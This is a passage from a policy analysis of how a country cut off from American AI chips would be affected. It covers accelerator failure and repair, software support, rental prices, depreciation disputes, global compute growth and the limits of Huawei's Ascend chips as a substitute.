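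Evidence over longer periods comes from older machines. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 per cent of the accelerators survived three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent had survived in that section's coolest positions, but only a little over 60 per cent in its warmest. Goedecke uses the study to dispute a popular claim that accelerators last "three years at the most" under heavy use, which the article traces to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google engineer. Goedecke also cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server using the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

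The next table shows how many chips would remain if the partner could replace none of them. It uses the combined Delta rate, the top of Delta's range for H100s, and the ceiling from the Llama 3 job.

| Chips lost each year | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |

Even at a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, it would take more than seven years for the partner to lose half its chips. A reactor with one reload of fuel in storage stops completely after a little over two years on average. The table uses a constant failure rate, so it may understate failures in later years, especially in a hot or badly run data centre. But a partner that feared a cutoff could buy spares in advance. At a failure rate of 3 per cent a year, spares equal to 15 per cent of the cluster would keep it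 at full strength for five years.

### Racks in which the parts depend on one another

The Delta figures come from servers with four or eight accelerators. The newest Blackwell systems connect many more, so one fault can affect more chips. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that the accelerators in a GB300 rack communicate through 18 switch chips, and that each accelerator has one link to every switch chip. If a switch chip fails, all 72 accelerators lose a link.

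These connections caused problems early on. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper wiring in the GB200, the previous model, was still unreliable after long testing, and that operators lacked good tools to diagnose the faults. At the time, even leading AI companies could not complete their largest training runs on these racks. Patel and Nishball expected rapid improvement, so a partner buying racks in late 2026 should have fewer problems.

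Newer evidence still suggests that the links between accelerators are a weak spot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the faults on these links to failed switches. But in one large deployment, the operators' software automatically resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures.

Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its Korean cluster, which used Blackwell chips in ordinary eight-chip servers. Five of the failures were on the links between accelerators. The overall rate was about 4.9 failures per 1,000 servers a day, roughly twice the rate of interruptions in Meta's larger job. However, the two teams counted differently, and Lablup's sample is small. The operators replaced one accelerator after the server could no longer detect it. That accelerator's memory had used up 254 spare rows, most of them in the last few weeks.

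No replacement rate for whole GB200 or GB300 racks is publicly known, but their chips sit in trays of four, so one failure can affect a whole tray. If 3 per cent of chips failed each year, 91 per cent would still work after three years, but only 69 per cent of trays would have all four chips working. The partner could recover much of the difference by moving good boards from damaged trays into others, if it had trained technicians and the means to test the rebuilt trays. Nvidia could make this harder by withholding its diagnostic software.

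### New machines need the most help

The Korean operators' experience shows what a supplier's engineers contribute when a cluster is new. Nvidia's local staff were part of the five-company team that ran the cluster. When the team first used 60 servers together, loading the training data took more than eight hours. Tests on two to four servers had not revealed the problem. The companies compared their measurements, found that thousands of small requests were overwhelming the storage system, and cut the loading time to less than eight minutes. The team also had trouble because Triton, a widely used programming tool, did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the new chips needed.

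Firmware faults can be just as damaging early on. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes how a large cloud company introduced its own network card. Faults of all kinds made 9.11 per cent of the equipment unavailable at first, but only 0.74 per cent after six months. Two problems with software and compatibility caused about 60 per cent of repairs to the cards. The company fixed each within 6 to 10 weeks because it controlled the firmware. A partner that lost its supplier's support in the first month might have been unable to fix either.

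Software updates can make chips faster after they are installed. Patel and Nishball measured training speed on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software and found a 57 per cent improvement during 2024. A partner with 128 H100s that was cut off in January 2024 would have kept its chips but missed a speed gain equivalent to more than 70 extra ones, unless its own programmers had found similar improvements. The gains shrink as a chip gets older. For a small Llama model, they found only slight progress between November 2024 and April 2025, nearly two years after mass production began.

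### Old software on working chips

Nvidia's CUDA software connects AI programs to its accelerators. In August 2025, Nvidia released CUDA 13, which dropped support for the Volta chips it had introduced in 2017. The chips kept working, and their owners could still use CUDA 12 and every program that ran on it. Nvidia also planned to issue security fixes for the last compatible driver into 2028. But Volta owners can't use a program that requires CUDA 13 unless it is adapted. The Korean cluster was already training with CUDA 13 in the autumn of 2025.

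A partner would normally receive new software versions for about eight years, and a cutoff would end them sooner. The partner could keep using the versions it already had to run its existing models indefinitely and train new ones of a similar design. It would have trouble running other developers' new models if they relied on newer software features. A country with strong programmers could adapt many of these models, since much AI software is open-source, but a hospital or small company probably could not.

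The supplier would also struggle to keep updates from reaching the partner. Nvidia lets anyone download its ordinary drivers and CUDA for free, so someone abroad could pass on a copy. Software that needs to check for a paid licence is easier to withhold. The chip-sharing software described earlier, for example, slows down when it can't obtain a licence. But most large training jobs don't need that software, because each job has whole accelerators to itself.

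Losing security fixes would be a greater problem for a cloud company than for a ministry that uses its own isolated cluster. In July 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia tool that could let one customer on a shared server take over the whole machine. A cloud company that could not fix such a flaw would have to stop sharing servers between customers or accept the risk. The ministry could disconnect its machines from the internet and keep using them.

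### Russia after Nvidia left

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and closed its Russian operations that October. Russian customers lost local support for the accelerators they had already installed. Two of the largest owners, the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, had built clusters of A100s in 2021. Both released new language models in 2023, presumably using those clusters.

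This is good evidence that a cluster can keep running for a year without the manufacturer's support. It is weaker evidence about longer periods, because no public record shows how many of the chips failed. Russia also kept obtaining Nvidia equipment through other countries, much as its airlines obtained aircraft parts, so its engineers did not have to rely only on what they had in 2022.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

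China is a tougher test because owners of banned chips there have never had official support. Around a dozen small companies repair these chips, mostly H100s, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The United States banned H100 sales to China in September 2022, before the chip's launch, so those H100s came through unofficial channels. Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* explains that Nvidia can't offer support there, and years of heavy use are causing more of the chips to fail.

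The repair trade is substantial. The Decoder describes one company that started repairing AI chips in late 2024 and handles up to 500 a month. It has 256 servers for testing them under data-centre conditions. Another company repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10 per cent of the chip's original price, far less than a smuggled replacement would cost.

At full capacity, these two companies alone could repair 8,400 chips a year. At Delta's H100 replacement rate, about a million chips would produce that many failures a year. Chips in China may fail more often because they run continuously, sometimes after rough handling by smugglers. Many repairs may also be for minor faults, and the companies may not always work at capacity. Even so, the Delta rate looks too low to use for a partner that runs its chips hard.

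A repair shop can replace a connector or power component and take parts from dead boards, but it can't make a new processor or memory stack, so some chips can't be repaired. GB300 racks would be harder to repair than H100 boards because of their liquid cooling and dense wiring. But the supplier could not stop repairs by law alone, because shops with no American assets or customers have little reason to obey General Prohibition Ten.

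### Chipmaking machines

Ending service would disrupt the machines that make chips more than the chips themselves. A lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, has parts that must stay aligned to within a few nanometres. Its light source also wears out in normal use. To make the light in the most advanced machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the tin gradually dirties a mirror that engineers must clean or replace. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, keeps engineers at or near its customers' factories. In 2024, €6.5 billion of its €28.3 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading installed machines. An accelerator needs no such alignment and has no part that wears out on a schedule.

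Some members of Congress want to use this dependence against China. In June 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered an amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, that would have the United States press its allies to require licences for servicing equipment in important Chinese chip factories. If the allies did not do so within 240 days, the United States would impose the requirement itself, using its jurisdiction over American parts and technology. The amendment allows one extension of up to 60 days but includes a warning that China could use the delay to stockpile machines and components.

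An earlier withdrawal suggests the effect would be serious but not immediate. In October 2022, new US rules restricted American support for advanced Chinese chip factories. Within days, American equipment companies pulled their engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large maker of memory chips. The company reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff and delayed its expansion, but kept its existing factory running and later introduced more advanced chips.

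## How soon would a partner feel the loss of new chips?

The day after a cutoff, a partner would still have all its existing chips, and most of them would still work years later. The harm would come from being unable to add more, and its size would depend on how fast everyone else was adding chips and what the partner wanted the new chips for.

A chip can age in three ways: it may stop working, its rental price may fall because customers can rent something better, or its share of the world's computing power may shrink as the total grows. A partner cut off from new chips would still have working ones for years, but its share of world computing power would halve in about nine months if the total kept growing at its recent pace. Rental prices are harder to predict, and they rose in 2026.

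Cloud companies rarely keep chips until they break. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google Cloud retired Nvidia's P100 after nine years and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, while the chips still worked. Both companies had dropped the older K80, also still working, after about seven years.

### What an hour of a chip's time earns

Many owners rent out their chips by the hour, so rents are a public measure of what an installed chip is worth to its users. The H100's rent has swung widely since 2023. The table combines prices from Zeoli, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

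| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Short rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short rental |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short rental |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rental |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Short rental, another index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
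| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |

These prices are not strictly comparable, because a one-year contract usually costs less per hour than a short rental. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that publishes price data on rented computing, put the difference between one-year and one-month terms for H100s at 14 per cent in August 2026. The drop from $8 to $1.70 therefore somewhat exaggerates the fall. Advertised rates are also well above what customers pay. Still, the H100 clearly lost most of its rental value in a little over two years and then recovered part of it.

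SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery to both demand and supply. Customers wanted far more computing for coding agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for anyone to run. Some kinds of computer memory came to cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in memory prices justified, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned purchases. By March 2026 it was almost impossible to find an H100 to rent. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and a few committed until 2028.

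The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon's cloud offered it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli found it renting for $1.02 to $1.58 in September 2026, a decline of about 18 per cent a year. Running one costs roughly $0.40 an hour, with five cents going to electricity and the rest to data-centre space. A six-year-old A100 therefore earns around three times what it costs to run. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that last into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

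The earnings also come early. Zeoli considers an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If customers rented it 70 per cent of the time, it would have earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. A partner cut off two years after that purchase would have earned back more than it paid. One that bought at the same price just before the low of October 2025 would have needed much longer, so two partners with identical chips could be in very different financial positions when cut off.

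Resale prices have been just as erratic. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, more than many buyers paid for new ones, and that prices then fell sharply. By October 2026 the newer B200 was reselling at 158 per cent of its original price, according to Silicon Data figures cited in HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). If a partner lost its supply in such a market, the chips it already owned would be worth more than it paid for them.

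### Do chips last three years or six?

Investors have argued since late 2025 about how long AI chips stay valuable, and the answer affects how much a cutoff would hurt. If chips become nearly worthless after three years, a cut-off partner's data centres would lose their usefulness almost as quickly as a reactor runs out of fuel. If chips stay useful for six years or more, the partner would have much longer to find another supplier or wait for a friendlier US government.

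The dispute began over depreciation, which spreads the cost of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. A $40,000 chip adds $13,300 a year to reported expenses over three years but only $6,700 over six, so a longer assumed life raises reported profits. The three largest cloud companies had settled on roughly six years by 2023, according to theCUBE Research, an industry analysis firm. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its schedule for servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI technology. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its schedule for similar equipment from 5 years to 5.5, according to *GPU Useful Life*.

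Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, accused the big technology companies of stretching these schedules to inflate their reported profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). He put the chips' real economic life at two to three years, according to *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026).

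Nvidia answered that older chips can be reused. A company that no longer wants them for training can sell them for use in inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and later in less demanding jobs. In December 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), examined this defence in CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* and concluded that resale markets would not support chip lives of five or six years.

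Kshirsagar argued that there were too few buyers for used chips. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, while most businesses that use AI rent it from cloud companies and have nowhere to install a used server. The firms able to run second-hand chips were largely the same ones trying to sell them. New generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months, before the market can absorb the old ones. Where electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much. As confirmation, Kshirsagar cited that month's rents of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100. He thought both had fallen to the cost of operation plus a small margin.

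That last point looks wrong on Zeoli's estimate of running costs, since $1.35 is more than three times $0.40. The estimate may omit some costs, however, such as staff. Rents then rose instead of falling further. On the services Ornn tracks, customers were renting 74 per cent of the listed A100s on March 1, 2026, and 90 per cent on September 1, even though the number listed had grown by 13 per cent and the price by 20 per cent. In Ornn's August price list, the hourly price of a five-year contract was 80 per cent of the one-month price for the A100, compared with 60 per cent for the H100 and 54 per cent for the B200. The A100 will be more than 11 years old when such a contract ends. But Ornn's analysts produced these longer-term prices themselves, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

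All this evidence comes from a period of shortage. The H100 also looked like an excellent asset in the summer of 2023, before its rental price fell by about four-fifths. Kshirsagar's argument about oversupply could still prove right if factories caught up with demand. Many of the people who dispute it sell chips, rent them out or trade in computing. But the evidence from 2026 contradicts the claim that chips are no longer useful after three years.

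The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that old chips that still work do not show that the accounts are right, because a chip has several values at once. Its exit value is what a buyer would pay today. Its replacement value is what the same computing power would cost to buy new, which falls quickly as chips improve. Its value in use is what it will earn for its present owner. An investor may care about all three, but a partner facing a cutoff should care mainly about value in use, because it isn't planning to sell its chips and can't buy replacements.

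For the same reason, Kshirsagar's point about electricity hardly applies to such a partner. A cloud company may unplug a working H100 because a new chip could make better use of the power. A partner that can't get the new chip will keep the H100 until it breaks or costs more to run than its work is worth. A cutoff would therefore probably lengthen the useful life of the chips already installed.

### A quarter of the share after 18 months

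Rents show what a chip earns, but a partner may care more about keeping up with other countries. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI chips and models, estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles roughly every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at about six times a year, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market after the release of ChatGPT.

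Suppose the world's total stock of AI chips doubles every nine months while a cut-off partner's stock stays fixed. After *t* months, the partner's share of the world's stock is its original share multiplied by 2^(−*t*/9). The share falls to a quarter of its original size after 18 months, or two doublings, and to a sixteenth after 36 months, or four doublings.

The table compares this with the number of chips still running if 3 per cent fail each year, the rate used earlier. The last column assumes that the world's monthly additions stay at their level on the day of the cutoff. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two share columns ignore failures.

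| Months after cutoff | Partner's chips still working | Share left if world stock doubles every nine months | Share left if world additions stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 98% | 50% | 59% |
| 18 | 96% | 25% | 42% |
| 27 | 93% | 13% | 32% |
| 36 | 91% | 6% | 27% |

Even if chip purchases stopped growing at once, a partner cut off from new chips would lose well over half its share of the world's stock in 18 months, because the world already buys so much each year compared with what it owns.

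Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips supply it. One per cent of that total was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, a large holding for most countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves 18 per cent for everyone else. To keep a 1 per cent share for 18 months, a partner would have to add three times as much computing power as it already had, and a cutoff would prevent that.

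### New sales and the total stock

Juniewicz and You measured sales per quarter, but the calculation concerns the total stock, which can grow at a different rate. If a country adds 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units in successive periods, its total goes 1, 3, 7, 15, and it will keep roughly doubling each period as long as additions keep doubling. If the country instead adds 8 units in every later period, the total goes to 23, 31 and 39, so it still grows, but by a smaller percentage each time.

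The stock of chips can also grow faster than annual sales for a while, as it probably did after 2023. Sales grew about sixfold that year, so the stock at the start of 2024 was small compared with the deliveries about to come. If sales then grew 2.5 times a year, the stock would have grown faster than that at first, then slowed towards the same rate. A projection on these assumptions has the stock growing about 2.7 times in the year to autumn 2026. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also from Epoch AI, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months. The two figures are close, so the assumption in the example seems reasonable.

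Retiring old chips reduces the total only slightly. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold each year, chips more than five years old would make up about 1 per cent of all the computing power ever sold.

How long the pace will last is less certain. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, earlier estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Although the title refers to capacity, Emberson also fitted the trend to quarterly sales, and the surge of 2023 probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. The later study found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appeared in its sales.

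The rent on a partner's chips can rise while its share of the world's stock falls. A partner cut off in October 2025 would have seen the one-year rent on its H100s rise 38 per cent by March 2026. If the world's stock was doubling every nine months, the partner's share would have fallen by about a third over the same period. Judging by rent alone, its finance ministry might have thought the cutoff was doing no harm.

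### Stopping growth rather than operation

A reactor with one reload in store would run out of fuel and stop producing electricity an average of 27 months after a cutoff. By then, a chip partner would have lost about seven-eighths of its share of world computing power, but it could still do more than nine-tenths of the work it did on the day of the cutoff. No hospital or tax office would have to switch off a system because the supplier had stopped selling, although the partner's computing power would no longer grow.

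However, a partner can sometimes feel a chip cutoff sooner than a fuel cutoff. A reactor with a reload in store runs at full power for the first year or more after a cutoff. A partner that had planned to double its computing power every nine months would have only half of what it planned after nine months, before the reactor operator had used any of its stored fuel.

A government could also put off dealing with a chip cutoff more easily than a fuel cutoff. A utility can work out the month its reactor must stop without new fuel, and ministers know voters will notice if the lights go out or bills rise sharply. There is no such deadline when a country's share of world computing power falls, so officials can delay from one quarter to the next.

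A partner would also recover slowly after a cutoff ended. Once nuclear fuel arrives, an operator can load it in a few weeks and return to full power. A partner that went without new chips for 18 months would have to quadruple its stock to regain its old share, and it would have to wait behind other customers. SemiAnalysis found in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online before August or September. The slow recovery makes the threat more serious for a partner that thinks ahead, but it also weakens the supplier's offer to end a cutoff in return for good behaviour, because the partner would have to wait for much of the benefit.

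### Who would be hurt first

A company with a finished building and no chips to put in it would feel the loss soonest. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 100-megawatt site holds about 48,000 GB300s. Rented at the $3 an hour each assumed earlier, which is well below recent rents for the B200, those chips would bring in about $3.5 million a day. The owner would start losing that income on the day the chips should have gone into service, and would still owe interest on the building.

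Without new chips, a developer of leading AI models would fall behind within months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train such models has grown about five times a year since 2020. A developer with a fixed cluster that could train a leading model in three months would need 15 months to match the leading models of the following year, and more than six years to match those of the year after. Better training methods would reduce the computing needed for a given result, but the developer's competitors could use them too and would have more chips.

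The largest sites have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the record for the most computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a developer that held the record at the time of a cutoff would have about a sixth of the new record 18 months later. Engineers who want to work on the largest models would probably have left before then.

Chip designs stay in use for leading work longer than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI measured each chip's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the publication of the last known leading model trained on it. Leading models were those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI left out chips that had trained such a model in the previous seven months, since developers might well use them again. The five remaining designs from the V100 onwards had a median lifespan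 of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The median for seven older designs was 2.6 years. These lifespans slightly overstate how long developers used the chips, because weeks or months can pass between the end of training and publication.

An analysis by the technology site SiliconANGLE gives a shorter window of one to two years in which only the newest chips are competitive for training. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI dates the last leading model trained on a chip, which can come well after the chip stops being the best choice.

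Nvidia announced the GB300 in March 2025. If it matches the median, some developer will still be training a leading model on it in early 2029, a little over two years after a cutoff in December 2026. But that developer would probably have a great many GB300s. An ageing design can remain useful for leading work because developers keep adding chips of the same type, which a cut-off partner couldn't do. With a fixed cluster, the partner would lose the ability to train leading models well before other developers stopped using the GB300 for them.

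For a cloud company that rents chips to ordinary businesses, a cutoff would limit its growth more than its income. The company could keep its existing customers and, in a market like that of 2026, charge them more when they renewed, but it would lose new customers who wanted the latest chips. Over several years, rivals could undercut its prices because newer chips do more computing per dollar and per unit of electricity.

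A government that runs existing models is at the other extreme. Suppose it uses its chips to translate documents, search records and answer questions about benefits. If its workload stays the same, it needs no more computing, however much the rest of the world adds. The cutoff would affect it only when its workload outgrew its chips or enough of them had failed. The same would be true of a forbidden military project that only ran an existing model on installed chips.

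Chip use seldom stays the same, though. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If a ministry's chips were busy half the time at the cutoff and its use doubled every year, they would be busy all the time after 12 months. The ministry would then have to ration them, cutting the least important work first.

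### Better software on the same chips

Software can delay that point. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this price is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. A partner with no new chips would miss the part of the fall that comes from better hardware. But much of the fall comes from smaller and more efficient models, which the partner can download if their developers publish them.

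In Ornn's figures, for example, a million tokens generated on an A100 working at full capacity cost about $0.28 in rent with Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, and $0.12 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The same chip at the same rent therefore produces more than twice as many tokens, and from a much more capable model. The newer model is sparse, meaning that it uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. The comparison is rough, because Ornn estimated the first figure and took the second from an outside test. The A100 was also cheaper per token than the H100 on gpt-oss-120b, although the tests of the two chips used different software set-ups.

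If the work each chip could do grew by 50 per cent a year, the ministry whose use doubles every year would fill its chips in nearly two and a half years instead of 12 months. If software doubled that work every year, the chips would never fill up.

Huang has stressed that Nvidia's software lets owners improve the performance of old chips and use them for many kinds of work, 박 reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Both executives have an interest in long-lived chips, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft owns a great many, but the record of the H100 and A100 so far supports their claims.

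The gains are smaller for the most demanding uses. Agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, need a lot of fast memory and quick links between chips, and both have improved greatly in recent hardware. SemiAnalysis found that large sparse models often run best on rack systems such as the GB300, though H100s can still be the best value for some training. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power alone. If those rates continued, a partner with fixed chips would have about a tenth of its original share of agent capacity after 18 months, compared with a quarter of its original share of computing power. Better software would not stop this decline, because owners of newer chips can usually run it too, often faster.

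## Where else could a cut-off partner get computing power?

A partner that could no longer buy American chips would find some computing power elsewhere in late 2026, but probably not enough to keep growing as fast as other countries. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of accelerators, produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power a year as Nvidia and can't meet demand in China. Most other chipmakers rely on factories that Washington can bar from supplying the partner. Renting chips abroad would be the quickest remedy, until Washington restricted that too.

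The table gives rough judgements for a medium-sized partner, such as a Gulf state, cut off in December 2026.

| Outside option | Likely quantity | Quality | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accelerators | Tens of thousands, if Beijing favours the partner | Adequate for running models, poor for training large ones | Months to a year |
| Chips from other American firms | None, if the cutoff covers the whole country | Close to Nvidia's | Not available |
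| Capacity rented abroad | Large in principle, but the market is nearly full | As good as the chips it can't buy | Days to months |
| Second-hand or smuggled chips | Thousands | Good, but without official support | Weeks to months |
| Own design, made in a foreign factory | None without American consent | Varies | Two to three years |
| Own factory | Very little | Many years behind | Ten years or more |

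### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in total computing power is wider, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American production, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former White House official who favours strict controls.

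Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, can do 2 quadrillion operations a second at the low precision often used to run models. Nvidia's B300, the accelerator in the GB300 rack, can do 13.5 quadrillion. To match the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42, a partner would need about 236,000 Ascend 950s, nearly a sixth of the chips Huawei makes in a year. Matching a one-gigawatt site with 500,000 GB300s would take more than two years of Huawei's entire output.

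How far Huawei's Ascend chips fall short of Nvidia's depends on the work. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips but make more use of Chinese ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The speed of running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. The Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, reads at half the speed of Nvidia's B300, a much smaller gap than in arithmetic. A ministry that wanted to translate documents could manage with Ascends, but a developer of leading models would find them a poor substitute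 for Nvidia's chips.

Ascends are no longer cheap, either. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But suppliers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan (over $35,000) for a 950DT card in September, according to a Reuters report cited in Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). At $35,000, Nvidia's advantage per dollar is nearly sixfold. Huxiu puts the price increase at 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and The Straits Times puts it at 60 per cent.

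Huawei's largest sites have the same shortage. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's biggest. Horinger has only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei makes too few chips to fill them, and its best chips do less work per unit of power than Nvidia's.

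### Who gets Huawei's chips

Chinese customers are already competing for what Huawei makes. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data centre, equal to half the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The older 910C had sold out in China by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Buyers are also turning to smaller makers. Huxiu cites a report that one of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself.

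Malaysia's experience shows how few Chinese AI chips have reached foreign buyers. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026. The ministry withdrew the statement within a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascends there. Sixteen months later Malaysia was again considering Huawei, for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that Malaysia had signed nothing, and that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

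Huawei has also looked for customers in Egypt and, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), in Latin America. But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported a retreat in September. Huxiu reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, confirmed that the company had no plans for a full overseas expansion for now and urged its suppliers to "make more". Huawei has rented out Ascend 950 computing to overseas customers since November 30, 2026, but TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) gives no volumes. No public count of Ascends installed outside China exists. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*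 (2026) notes that the company did not name the customers or break down the shipments.

A general shortage does not rule out sales to a favoured government. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing could easily decide that a diplomatic success was worth that many chips. Even an unsigned offer can help a partner bargain. Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that Huawei's bid to build a data centre for Egypt's government prompted the Trump administration to work on a counter-bid.

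The United States warned in 2025 that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American export rules, in an attempt to discourage such purchases. The warning relies on General Prohibition Ten, because American officials suspect that Huawei had the chips made with American technology and without permission. A partner that ignored the warning would risk penalties and, probably more important, its supply of Nvidia chips. A partner that had already been cut off would have lost that supply, so it would have much less reason to heed the warning.

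A partner that switched to Huawei would also become dependent on Beijing. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of these technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The Chinese commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and a simple sale of chips may fall outside the list. But a large cluster also needs designs, software and engineers, and Beijing could put conditions on supplying any of these. Its licensing of rare-earth exports in 2025 showed it was willing to use such controls in a dispute.

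### Why other chipmakers can't fill the gap

A cut-off partner could not turn to AMD, Google, Amazon or the several smaller American companies that design accelerators to compete with Nvidia's, because the export rules set limits by a chip's performance rather than its maker. When Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, it also restricted AMD's MI308, and AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million.

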